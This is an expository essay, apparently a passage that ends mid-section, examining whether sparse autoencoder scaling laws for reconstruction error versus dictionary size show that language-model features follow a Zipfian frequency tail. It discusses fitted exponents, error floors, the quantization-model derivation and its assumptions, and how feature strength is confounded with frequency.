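# Sparse autoencoder scaling laws as evidence about how often a model's features occur

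## What do sparse autoencoders measure, and what is a Zipfian tail of features?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, the subject model. It approximates each snapshot of that activity as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list, and researchers try to work out what each direction stands for, such as a language or a topic. The error falls as the list gets longer, roughly following a power law. One possible reason is that the subject model has a few very common features and an enormous number of rare ones, with frequencies that fall off the way word frequencies do in English. That pattern is Zipf's law, and several theories of why neural networks improve with size assume it. The autoencoder results look like a way to check that assumption, though how good a check they are depends on what an autoencoder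 measures.

### Activations, features and latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers x, called the activation, for every token. The entries of this vector are usually hard to interpret on their own. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron, which is one entry, in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

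The alternative is to look for meaningful directions instead of meaningful neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Features that are present together simply add up:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

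Here d₁ is the direction of feature 1, f₁ is its strength on this token (zero for most features on most tokens), and b is a constant offset. The formula allows more features than dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more nearly perpendicular ones. Two features with nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other, but this does little harm if both are rarely active. Elhage and colleagues use the name superposition for storing more features than there are dimensions, and they showed that small networks do this when the features in their artificial training data are sparse enough.

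The definition of a feature is less settled than the formula suggests. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions without firmly committing to any, and there may be no definite list of features. It therefore helps to use a separate word, latent, for the unit that an autoencoder learns. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent that matches Arabic script well, since Arabic makes up 81% of the tokens on which it is active but only 0.13% of the training tokens. However, this latent fails to fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different latent fires instead. Any count of how often features occur depends on whether two such latents are treated as one feature or two.

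### How the autoencoder works

An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the activation x into n numbers (one per latent), and a decoder, which turns those numbers back into an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Training sets the matrices W and D and the offsets b and c. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The columns of D are the directions of the latents, and the number of latents, n, is the dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

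With that many latents, reconstruction alone is too easy a goal, so training also has to keep most of them at zero. The older method adds a penalty to the squared error:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The last term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by a constant λ. It makes the autoencoder underestimate a feature's strength, even when a latent points in exactly the right direction. Suppose that a single feature is present at strength 3 and that such a latent has activation z. The loss is (3 − z)² + λz, and with λ = 1 its minimum is at z = 2.5. Gao and colleagues instead use TopK, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, and they train on the squared error alone.

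Sparsity is the number of latents active on a token. In a TopK autoencoder this number is k, which the researcher fixes in advance. With an L1 penalty, it is an average, written L0, that changes with λ and the rest of the training setup. TopK is therefore better suited to scaling measurements, because researchers can enlarge the dictionary without changing the sparsity.

Raw squared error depends on the scale of the activations, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of always predicting the mean activation. A normalised error of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than predicting the mean. Many papers instead report explained variance, which is one minus the normalised error.

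A tiny example shows the arithmetic. Take a subject model with two dimensions and a dictionary of three latents that point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Set the offsets to zero and let the encoder measure how far an activation extends along each direction. For a token with activation (3, 1) the readings are 3, 1 and −3, and the negative one counts as zero. With k = 2 the decoder adds 3 × (1, 0) to 1 × (0, 1) and returns the activation exactly. With k = 1 only the largest reading survives, the reconstruction is (3, 0), and the squared error is 1. If the mean activation is (0, 0), predicting the mean costs 3² + 1² = 10, so the normalised error on this token is 0.1. (In practice researchers average both errors over many tokens before they divide.)

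If we restore k = 2 but delete the latent along (0, 1), the reconstruction is again (3, 0) and the error is again 0.1, so a missing latent can produce the same error as a tight sparsity limit.

A latent's firing rate is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. Bricken and colleagues call this feature density, although it may differ from the frequency of any feature. A dead latent is one that has stopped firing altogether, which Gao and colleagues define as no activity in 10 million tokens. Dead latents can make n misleading. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier autoencoder with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive, and they reduced the dead share to 7% in their own largest autoencoder. Under their threshold, a working latent for a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens would also usually count as dead.

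### Zipf's law and its exponents

Zipf's law began as an observation about words. In one well-known collection of American English, "the" accounts for nearly 7% of all words, and "of", in second place, for slightly over 3.5%. In general, rank the items from most to least common, and the law gives the i-th item the frequency

p_i = C × i^(−s)

where C is a constant and s is the rank exponent, close to 1 for words. Taking logarithms gives log p_i = log C − s log i, so on a plot with logarithmic axes the law appears as a straight line with slope −s. If the item at rank 10 has a frequency of 1 in 100 and the item at rank 1,000 has a frequency of 1 in 10,000, then rank has risen by two powers of ten, frequency has fallen by two, and s is 1.

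A straight stretch among common items doesn't reliably continue among rare ones, however. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws*, an analysis of word counts from the Gutenberg corpus, gives a slope near 1 for common words and an exponent above 2 for very infrequent ones. The law also doesn't fit every text. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, tried three versions of it on more than 30,000 English texts, and one version fitted over 40% of them across the whole range of frequencies. Features are harder to count than words because nobody has a list of a network's features.

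If the list of features is infinite, their frequencies have a finite sum only when s > 1. To see why, group the ranks into blocks that double in length: rank 1, ranks 2 to 3, ranks 4 to 7, and so on. Each block has twice as many features as the one before, and each feature is about 2^(−s) times as frequent, so the block's total frequency changes by a factor of about 2^(1−s). These totals stay about the same when s = 1 and grow when s < 1, so the sum is infinite in both cases. When s > 1, they shrink fast enough for the sum to converge. The sum is the average number of features active on a token, so it must be finite.

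The excess over 1 therefore deserves its own symbol, α = s − 1, the tail exponent. When α is positive, the total frequency of all features beyond rank n is approximately

C × n^(−α) / α

and small changes in α have enormous effects. Suppose a dictionary captures the million most common features and nothing else. On this formula, with s = 1.1 it still misses about 24% of all feature occurrences. With s = 1.5 it misses less than 0.1%.

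A Zipfian distribution over a finite list of features can have any exponent. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark that tests autoencoders on artificial activations with known features, uses 16,384 features with s = 0.5, which makes α negative. The simple formula for the tail then no longer applies, and the share that a dictionary misses depends on how many features the list contains.

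Four exponents recur in the research on this question, and they are easy to confuse.

| Symbol | Name | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| s | Rank exponent | How fast feature frequency falls with rank |
| α | Tail exponent, s − 1 | How fast the total frequency beyond rank n shrinks as n grows |
| a | Loss exponent | How fast measured reconstruction error falls with dictionary size, above any constant floor |
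| β | Tiling exponent | How fast error on one multidimensional feature falls as more latents cover it |

The source papers assign these letters differently. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write frequency as i^(−(1+α)), which agrees with the table. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, write it as 1/i^α, so their α is s, as is Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses β for s. Gao and colleagues use α and β for fitted coefficients of an error curve, which do not refer to feature frequencies. A value of α copied from one paper into another's formula can therefore be off by exactly 1.

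### The assumption and the theories that need it

Researchers often make this assumption when they set up an experiment. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) wanted to train networks whose neurons each respond to a single feature, so they needed artificial data with known features, and they used 512. Feature i was present in an example with probability ε_i, and when present it had a random strength between 0 and 1. In their main task, a fixed random projection compressed the 512 values into 64 dimensions, and the network had to recover them. By default every feature had the same frequency, 1 in 64, so eight were active on average. In further runs they made ε_i proportional to i^(−1.1), citing Zipf's law as the reason. This corresponds to s = 1.1 and α = 0.1, and makes the most common feature about 955 times as frequent as the rarest.

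In those runs, the number of single-feature neurons kept rising well after the loss had levelled off, because the rare features took a long time to learn and made little difference to the loss. A flat loss curve therefore does not mean that a model has stopped learning rare features.

Jermyn and colleagues were not trying to discover how often a real network's features occur, so their choice of 1.1 is not evidence about it. Elhage and colleagues mostly gave all features equal sparsity. *Beyond SAEs* does the same by default but also tries four Zipf exponents. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) supports the Zipfian choice with the hypothesis that a similar mechanism may shape the frequencies of words and features, because both are units of meaning, words in sentences and features in a language model's computation. This is a reasonable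 guess, but α is the number that matters, and the analogy doesn't provide a value for s.

Liu and colleagues trained toy networks of varying width on features with chosen frequencies. When superposition was weak, a network represented only the most common features, and its loss was proportional to the total frequency of the features it left out. The loss then followed a power law, with exponent close to s − 1, only when the frequencies also followed a power law. When superposition was strong, the network represented every feature with some overlap, and the loss was inversely proportional to the width for a wide range of frequency distributions. Liu and colleagues report that four families of open language models fit the strong case. If they are right, a language model's own scaling law can be explained without a Zipfian tail, so it is little evidence that one exists.

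Michaud and colleagues work through the simplest case for autoencoders, in which every feature is one direction, either off or on at full strength, and all the directions are perpendicular. One latent then reconstructs a feature completely and a second adds nothing, so the best use of n latents is to cover the n most common features. The remaining error comes from the rarer features and falls as n^(−α). The argument mirrors the quantization model of neural scaling, a theory in which networks acquire discrete skills in order of frequency. Michaud and colleagues assume a tail of feature frequencies and predict the error curve from it. Using a measured curve as evidence for the tail reverses that inference, and they acknowledge that the true feature frequencies are unknown.

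Inferring a Zipfian tail from error curves relies on the learned latents, which is a particular worry because an autoencoder can lower its error without finding the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used test data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time, and autoencoders whose dictionary size and sparsity matched the data. Three common designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained 67 to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A plain TopK autoencoder recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a similar mismatch on their benchmark, where Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true features best despite poor reconstruction. The inference therefore requires testing both how feature frequencies relate to the learned latents and how those latents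 relate to the error curve.

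## How does reconstruction error fall as the dictionary grows?

The most detailed curve of reconstruction error against dictionary size comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 small, GPT-4, and a series of smaller models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. They used activations from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. They took these activations five sixths of the way through the network in the GPT-4 series and three quarters of the way through in GPT-2 small, because they expected a layer near the end to contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. They also rescaled every activation vector to the same length so that tokens with unusually large activations wouldn't dominate the error.

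"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" covers dictionaries from 2,048 latents (on GPT-2 small) to 16 million (on GPT-4), a roughly 8,000-fold range. No single curve covers the whole range, partly because the error depends on the length of training as well as the number of latents.

### Training to a budget and training to convergence

Gao and colleagues used two rules for when to stop training. Under the first, they fixed an amount of compute and looked for the lowest error that any dictionary size could reach with it, even if more training would have lowered the error further. This lowest error follows a power law in compute, although the smallest autoencoders are off the trend. The result is useful for planning a training run but less so for counting features, because extra compute allows both more latents and more training, and the curve doesn't separate their effects.

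Under the second rule, Gao and colleagues trained each autoencoder until its error had almost stopped falling. This comes closer to isolating the effect of dictionary size, but it takes a lot of compute. The number of tokens needed for convergence grew with the number of latents, n, roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4. At the GPT-4 rate, a dictionary with 32 times as many latents needs only about 9.5 times as many tokens, so with k fixed the average latent is active on about 30% as many training tokens as before. They point out that this trend must eventually break down, because each latent would have almost no tokens to learn from. Latents for rare features would presumably run out of training tokens first.

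Gao and colleagues trained the 16-million-latent autoencoder on 40 billion tokens but ran out of compute before it converged, and they left it out of the converged series. More training would have lowered its error by an unknown amount, so we can't use it to determine whether the converged curve continues to 16 million latents.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an earlier compute study on a much smaller model, a four-layer transformer. The researchers trained autoencoders on the residual stream after the third layer, varying the number of latents and the number of training steps. Compute is proportional to the product of these two numbers, so the researchers could look for the best split at each compute budget. However, they tracked the squared error plus five times the L1 penalty, so their curves don't show reconstruction error at fixed sparsity. In one comparison, halving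 the number of latents and doubling the training changed the squared error and the penalty by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%. With a fixed dataset, the loss kept falling as they enlarged the dictionary to several million latents. This agrees with the direction of the trend in Gao and colleagues' results, but it doesn't provide a loss exponent to compare with theirs.

### The joint law

For the converged GPT-4 autoencoders, Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to every combination of dictionary size and sparsity:

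L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

This looks complicated, but for any fixed k it is a power law plus a constant. The dictionary size n appears only in the first term, where the factors that multiply ln n add up to the loss exponent:

a = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k

The second term is the floor. With k = 32, ln k is 3.47, and the formula reduces to

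L(n, 32) ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.199

At 2^20 latents (about 1 million), the first term is 0.157 and the total error is 0.356. At 2^24 latents (about 16.8 million), they are 0.100 and 0.299. The values at 2^24 are extrapolated, since the converged series had no autoencoder of that size.

The same calculation for three values of k gives the following.

| k | Loss exponent a | Floor | Error at 2^20 latents | Error at 2^24 latents | Growth in n that halves the error above the floor |
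|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.41 | about 770-fold |
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.30 | about 71-fold |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.23 | about 23-fold |

The loss exponent for GPT-4 more than doubles between k = 8 and k = 128, and the researcher chooses k. How often a feature occurs in GPT-4 can't depend on that choice, so the loss exponent can't equal the tail exponent of the features at every k.

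The training method also affects how steeply error falls. Gao and colleagues found that, at an L0 of 128, error falls more steeply with dictionary size for TopK autoencoders than for ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty. Again, the subject model was the same and only the autoencoder changed.

The law also stops holding when k is close to the number of dimensions, because the autoencoder can then use its k latents as ordinary coordinates and reconstruction becomes trivial. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions at each layer, and autoencoders trained on it with k = 512 learn many latents that are active on a large share of tokens. Their error is also much less sensitive to n.

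### What the floor does to the slope

Gao and colleagues didn't expect to need a floor. With enough latents, an autoencoder could have one pointing in nearly every possible direction, and it could then reconstruct any activation almost perfectly even with k = 1. They included a floor because their fits were substantially worse without one. It is therefore safest to read the floor as a description of how the curve bends over the sizes they trained, and not as a proven limit. (What the remaining error consists of is a separate dispute.)

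The floor makes a large difference to how steep the curve appears. On logarithmic axes, the local slope of the total error is the loss exponent multiplied by the share of the error that lies above the floor. With k = 32 and 2^20 latents this is

0.163 × 0.157 / 0.356 ≈ 0.07

which is less than half the fitted exponent. Doubling the dictionary at this point lowers the total error by about 5%, whereas a pure power law with exponent 0.163 would lower it by 11%. The slope also changes along the curve, from about 0.09 at 2^15 latents to about 0.05 at 2^24.

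If one of these numbers were the tail exponent α, the formula for a Zipfian tail would imply that a dictionary of the million most common features misses about 10% of all feature occurrences (for α = 0.163) or about 36% (for α = 0.07). Which estimate to use depends on whether the error floor is separate from the features in the tail, and we can't tell from the error curve alone.

### Why the exponent and the floor trade off

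For a fixed k, the fit has three unknowns (the power law's multiplier, its exponent and the floor), so errors at two dictionary sizes can't determine them. For example, the k = 32 law gives errors of 0.445 at 2^16 latents and 0.356 at 2^20, and every curve in this table passes through both points exactly.

| Assumed floor | Exponent needed | Error at 2^18 latents | Error at 2^24 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
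| 0 | 0.08 | 0.398 | 0.284 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.397 | 0.290 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.395 | 0.299 |
| 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.390 | 0.321 |

A third measurement halfway between the two barely helps, because the curve with no floor and the curve with a floor of 0.20 differ there by less than 1%. A slightly different learning rate could plausibly hide that difference. A much larger dictionary separates the curves better, but large dictionaries are the hardest to train to convergence, and undertraining raises the error, which bends the curve in the same way as a floor.

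This also happens with real data. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted the law of Gao and colleagues to 844 autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the language models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most layers have only two dictionary sizes in common, so they could not fit a floor there. At three layers of the 2B model with more sizes, they fitted the curve with and without a floor. At k = 50, the exponents were 0.38 to 0.40 with a floor and 0.12 to 0.23 without one. Including the floor therefore raised the exponent by a factor of about 1.7 to 3.

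Zaher and colleagues also compared the floor formula with three alternatives at six layers in the two models, and it scored best at five of them on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. This is some evidence that the bend is real, but the autoencoders weren't equally well trained. Training budgets in Gemma Scope grow more slowly than dictionary size, and Zaher and colleagues discarded measurements that broke the expected pattern, mostly at the two largest sizes, about 500,000 and 1 million latents.

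Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, provide the clearest comparison with GPT-4 because they also used a sparsity of 32. They trained autoencoders on activations from the middle of Llama-3.1 8B, with four dictionary sizes from 16,000 to 128,000 latents. They used BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents per token rather than the number on each token. Their fitted law has one term for dictionary size and another for the amount of distinct training data. Its error floor is 0.24 and its loss exponent is 0.49, about three times the 0.16 that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4.

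The errors look much more alike than the exponents. At the largest training budget, 1.28 billion tokens, the best errors on Llama for the four dictionary sizes were 0.347, 0.319, 0.297 and 0.280. A straight line on logarithmic axes from the smallest dictionary to the largest has a slope of 0.10. Over the same range of sizes, the GPT-4 law has a slope of 0.09. So most of the threefold gap between the exponents comes from how each fit divides a similar curve between a power law and a floor. The gap is not evidence of a difference between the features of Llama and GPT-4.

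Koriagin and colleagues also measured the effect of undertraining directly. With 1.28 billion training tokens, going from 64,000 to 128,000 latents lowered the error by 0.017. With half as many tokens, the same step lowered it by only 0.012, even though the smallest dictionary did almost equally well on either budget. Using only the shorter runs would have produced a sharper bend in the error curve and probably a higher fitted floor. When they fitted the law to the three smaller dictionaries, it predicted the largest dictionary's error well at the full budget but less accurately at the smaller ones. They ran each configuration once, so these results have no error bars.

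### How far the power law extends

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) fitted similar curves to text embeddings, in which one vector represents a whole passage instead of a single token. Their data came from the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 computer science papers. The loss exponent rose from 0.12 at k = 16 to 0.18 at k = 128. The error also followed a power law in compute, with exponents from 0.11 at k = 16 to 0.16 at k = 64.

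O'Neill and colleagues fitted no floor, so those figures should be compared with the local slope of the GPT-4 law, not with the GPT-4 figures they closely resemble. At about 6,000 latents, that slope is 0.09 for k = 16 and 0.14 for k = 128, so error falls somewhat faster on embeddings than on GPT-4 activations. Both sets of figures increase with k, which suggests that the increase isn't peculiar to GPT-4 or to activations for single tokens.

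*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measures the same relationship for cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but predict the outputs of a model's layers from activations at earlier points. With 10 active latents per layer, unexplained variance fell as n^(−0.16), or about 11% for each doubling of n, again with no floor in the fit. The paper describes this exponent as being of the same order as those of Gao and colleagues. The agreement is loose, since total error under the GPT-4 law has a slope of only about 0.07 at k = 10 and these dictionary sizes. It is unclear whether the two should agree, because a transcoder can use latents from several layers to predict one output.

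A good overall fit can also leave the width exponent almost undetermined. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds a third variable to the joint law: g, the number of latents that remain when researchers keep only the first part of a dictionary. The fit has an R² of 0.978. But with every latent kept (g = n) and k = 32, the published coefficients give a loss exponent of about 0.01, with a floor of 0.08. Rounding in the coefficients could move that exponent by several hundredths in either direction. Presumably k and g account for most of the variation in error, and the three dictionary sizes provide little information about the effect of n.

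| Fit | Dictionary sizes | Span in powers of ten | Floor | Loss exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues, text embeddings | 3,072 to 13,824 | 0.7 | none | 0.12 to 0.18 |
| *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, k = 32 | 16,000 to 65,000 | 0.6 | 0.08 | about 0 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, transcoders | 8,192 to 32,768 | 0.6 | none | 0.16 |
| Koriagin and colleagues, Llama-3.1 8B | 16,000 to 128,000 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
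| Zaher and colleagues, three layers of Gemma 2 2B | 16,000 to at most 1 million | up to 1.8 | fitted for each layer | 0.38 to 0.40 |

None of these fits spans a factor of 100, and four of the five span less than a factor of 10. Over a range that short, almost any smooth, slowly falling curve looks straight on logarithmic axes. The later work confirms that error keeps falling as dictionaries grow, with diminishing returns, across several models and types of autoencoder. It is much weaker evidence that the curve is a power law, and weaker still for any particular exponent.

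### Larger subject models

Gao and colleagues also held k at 32 and varied the subject model within the GPT-4 series. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their loss exponents were worse, so each doubling of the dictionary reduced the error less. Gao and colleagues report an exponent of about 0.26 for GPT-2 small, which is outside that series.

Koriagin and colleagues saw a similar effect on the level of the error. With 32,000 latents, the lowest error was 0.204 on Qwen3-1.7B and 0.257 on Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family. They compared the models at only one dictionary size, so their results don't show whether the exponent also gets worse.

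The difference is much larger for a very small model. Anthropic reports a normalised error of 0.16 on its four-layer transformer, with 131,072 latents and an average of 33 active. The GPT-4 law gives 0.42 at the same dictionary size and k = 32. The comparison is rough, because the layers, the autoencoders and possibly the normalisation differ. Still, 0.16 is below 0.20, the floor that the GPT-4 law predicts at that sparsity however large the dictionary, so the floor evidently isn't the same for all sparse autoencoders.

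One explanation for the higher error in larger models is that they represent more rare features, so a dictionary of any given size leaves out a bigger share of their features. This would fit a Zipfian tail that gets heavier as models grow. But a larger model may also have more features active on each token, and then 32 active latents would leave more of the activation unexplained even if the dictionary contained every feature. Gao and colleagues kept the number of active latents (k) at 32 across the series, so their comparison can't separate the two explanations.

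## What error curve would a Zipfian tail produce, and can the inference be reversed?

We need a theory to turn an autoencoder's loss exponent into a claim about the model's features. The simplest one comes from Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, who treat a dictionary as a fixed number of latents, n, to divide among the features. It is easiest to derive the error curve from known feature frequencies first, then try to infer the frequencies from the curve.

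### From frequencies to an error curve

In the simplest case, feature i is present on a fraction p_i of tokens, always at strength 1, and one latent can capture it completely. Each occurrence of a feature without a latent adds 1 to the squared error. Because the feature directions are perpendicular, these errors add up even if some features tend to occur together.

The average error is therefore the total frequency of the uncovered features, which is lowest when the dictionary covers the n most common ones:

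error(n) = p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + p_(n+3) + …

Under Zipf's law, this is the tail sum given earlier, approximately C × n^(−α) / α, so the loss exponent a equals the tail exponent α.

For example, with α = 0.5 and an infinite list of features, 1,000 latents miss about 2.4% of feature occurrences and 4,000 miss about 1.2%. Halving the error always takes 2^(1/α) times as many latents, which is 4 times as many at α = 0.5 and about 71 times as many at the exponent fitted to GPT-4 with k = 32.

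Michaud, Gorton and McGrath also add a penalty λ whenever a latent is active. A covered feature then adds λ to the loss instead of nothing, so the training loss is a power law plus a constant, with the same exponent. With an L1 penalty, part of that constant also appears in the reconstruction error, because the penalty makes the autoencoder reconstruct every covered feature slightly too weakly. This error floor would be unrelated to undiscovered features. It doesn't apply to the GPT-4 curves, since TopK has no such penalty.

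The Zipfian frequencies were introduced to reproduce the power laws already observed in autoencoders, so the theory's match to the measured curve can't also count as a successful prediction.

### The quantization model

The algebra comes from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which proposes an explanation for why language models improve with size. In this theory, a network's knowledge consists of discrete units called quanta, such as facts or algorithms, each of which the network either has or lacks. Larger networks have more quanta, starting with the most useful. If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens where it helps, the avoidable loss is proportional to the total frequency of the quanta that the network hasn't learned. With Zipfian frequencies, this loss then falls as the same n^(−α).

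The autoencoder version replaces quanta with features, which has two advantages. The quantization model assumes that each token depends on at most one quantum, but Michaud, Liu and colleagues found that the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, which suggests that several quanta are involved. The autoencoder version doesn't need this assumption if its features are perpendicular. The number of latents is also known, whereas the number of quanta in a language model must be guessed from its parameter count.

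Michaud, Liu and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies they chose. As predicted, the networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. However, the exponent relating loss to network size did not match α across the values they tried. It was below α when α was small and above α when α was large. They suggest that network size may affect both how much a network can store and how well it trains. The loss exponent was therefore a biased estimate of α even on data built to satisfy the theory.

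Their attempt to measure the frequencies of quanta in a real language model was less precise. They clustered 10,000 tokens by which parameters mattered for predicting them. Cluster size fell with rank at a slope of 1.24, where the theory predicted 1.08. They put the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more, which is over twice the tail exponent of 0.08 they were trying to measure.

### What the derivation takes for granted

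The full list of assumptions behind a = α is long:

- Every feature is one direction, and all the directions are perpendicular.
- A feature is either absent or present at a strength that is the same for all features.
- Each latent responds to one feature, and one latent is enough to capture it.
- The sparsity limit never prevents the autoencoder from using a latent it needs.
- Training finds the best possible dictionary, with no dead latents.
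- The list of features is so long that the dictionary never gets near its end.
- Frequencies follow a power law with s greater than 1.

Some of these are false as stated. A dictionary of a million perpendicular directions would need a space with a million dimensions, which is far more than the models in these studies have. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath acknowledge that real features aren't perpendicular and that latents don't divide neatly among them, and they accept the assumptions for convenience. The sparsity assumption looks doubtful too, because the measured exponent for GPT-4 depends on k, which doesn't appear anywhere in the derivation. (Multidimensional features, which can use many latents each, are a separate problem with its own literature.)

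The last assumption can't hold for the most common features either. Liu and colleagues note that no feature can occur on more than 100% of tokens, which limits the average number of active features. For an infinite Zipfian list, the limit is about 2.6 features per token at α = 0.5 and 6.8 at α = 0.16. If a token typically has 32 active features, frequencies must fall more slowly among the common features than among the rare ones. Zipf's law could still describe the tail, but then the theory doesn't determine the height of the error curve, and only its slope at large n is informative.

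The assumptions about latents and training matter more, because if they fail, the error may no longer reflect how many features the dictionary has captured. The theory predicts zero error when there are as many latents as true features, but the three designs that failed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* left about 30% of the variance unexplained. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, reports that when frequencies were heavy-tailed, 7 to 9% of the true directions had a close match in the dictionary, and almost all of these were among the most common. So common features were still more likely to be captured, but most of the reduction in error came from latents that matched no single feature.

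The mismatch was even greater in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026). Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data with nested features, and none recovered the true dictionary. Reconstruction was still nearly perfect because the autoencoders used about ten times as many latents per example as there were active features. Plascencia concludes that trained autoencoders need not reach the minimum of their objective, whereas the derivation assumes they do.

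*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a recovery theorem under weaker assumptions. Directions may overlap to a limited degree, and the dictionary's error only has to be within a constant factor of the best possible. Under these assumptions, a dictionary of n latents recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds some constant times the total frequency of all features beyond rank n.

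This supports the idea that dictionaries learn the most common features first, but the guarantee covers very few of them. For Zipfian frequencies, it covers about n^(1−1/s) features, again up to a constant. Ignoring that constant, a million latents are guaranteed to recover about 100 features at s = 1.5 and about 7 at s = 1.16. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger fraction in simulations and don't think the bound is tight. Their theorem also assumes that the sparsity matches the data and that every feature's strength varies over the same range. The second assumption excludes the next problem.

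### The curve weighs features by strength as well as frequency

Suppose all the assumptions hold except that features differ in strength. A missed occurrence of feature i now costs its squared strength, so the feature's total contribution to the error is its importance:

w_i = p_i × (average squared strength when present)

The best dictionary of n latents covers the n most important features, and its error is the total importance of the rest. Each added latent lowers the error by exactly the importance of the feature it covers. In this idealised case we can reverse the inference completely, but we recover the distribution of the features' importance rather than their frequency.

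Under the GPT-4 scaling law at k = 32, adding one latent to an autoencoder with about a million lowers the normalised error by about 2.4 × 10^(−8). If every feature had the same strength and 32 were active on an average token, the millionth feature would occur about once in 1.3 million tokens. If that feature were only a third as strong as the others, it would have to occur nine times as often, or about once in 140,000 tokens, to lower the error by the same amount.

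Taken to the extreme, frequency can drop out altogether. Here are two imaginary networks with equally long lists of features.

| Rank of feature | Network A: frequency relative to rank 1 | Network A: strength | Network B: frequency | Network B: strength relative to rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | same for all | same for all | 1 |
| 100 | 1/1,000 | same for all | same for all | 1/32 |
| 10,000 | 1/1,000,000 | same for all | same for all | 1/1,000 |

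In network A, feature frequency has a Zipfian tail, falling as i^(−1.5). In network B, every feature is equally common, but squared strength falls as i^(−1.5). Importance falls in the same way in both, so their ideal error curves are identical at every dictionary size, even though network B has no rare features.

The two networks might still be distinguishable in real training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that autoencoders have difficulty learning very rare features, and a dictionary for network A would have few examples of that network's rarest features. Their benchmark sets feature frequency and strength separately, so a researcher could build both networks and compare how much training data a dictionary needs for each.

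Intermediate cases are more plausible than network B. If squared strength falls with rank as i^(−μ), the loss exponent is α + μ. An exponent of 0.16 could then come from α = 0.06 and μ = 0.10, or from α = 0.26 and μ = −0.10 if rarer features are stronger. Because α is small, even a slight trend in strength changes its inferred value by a large proportion.

Random variation in strength is less of a problem. Liu and colleagues drew every feature's strength from the same range, 0 to 2, which only multiplied the predicted error by 4/3.

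Michaud, Liu and colleagues worked out a similar case for quanta, in which learning a rarer quantum reduces the loss more each time that quantum is used. The loss then has an extra factor that grows with log n, where n is the number of quanta learned. I calculate from their formula that the local exponent is about 0.11 when α = 0.16 and n is a million. The curve would still look like a power law, but its exponent would be almost a third lower than α.

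We lack direct evidence about features' strengths. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* reports similar exponents for latents' mean squared activation and firing frequency, with both falling faster than a power law in the tail. If latents resemble features, this is mild evidence against a case as extreme as network B.

### A lognormal population

Even if strengths were equal, a curve that looks like a power law could come from frequencies with some other distribution. The shape rules out some distributions, such as the exponential and linear ones that failed to produce a power law in Liu and colleagues' toy networks under weak superposition. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the features' importances follow a bell curve, is harder to exclude. It has many rare or weak features but no power-law tail.

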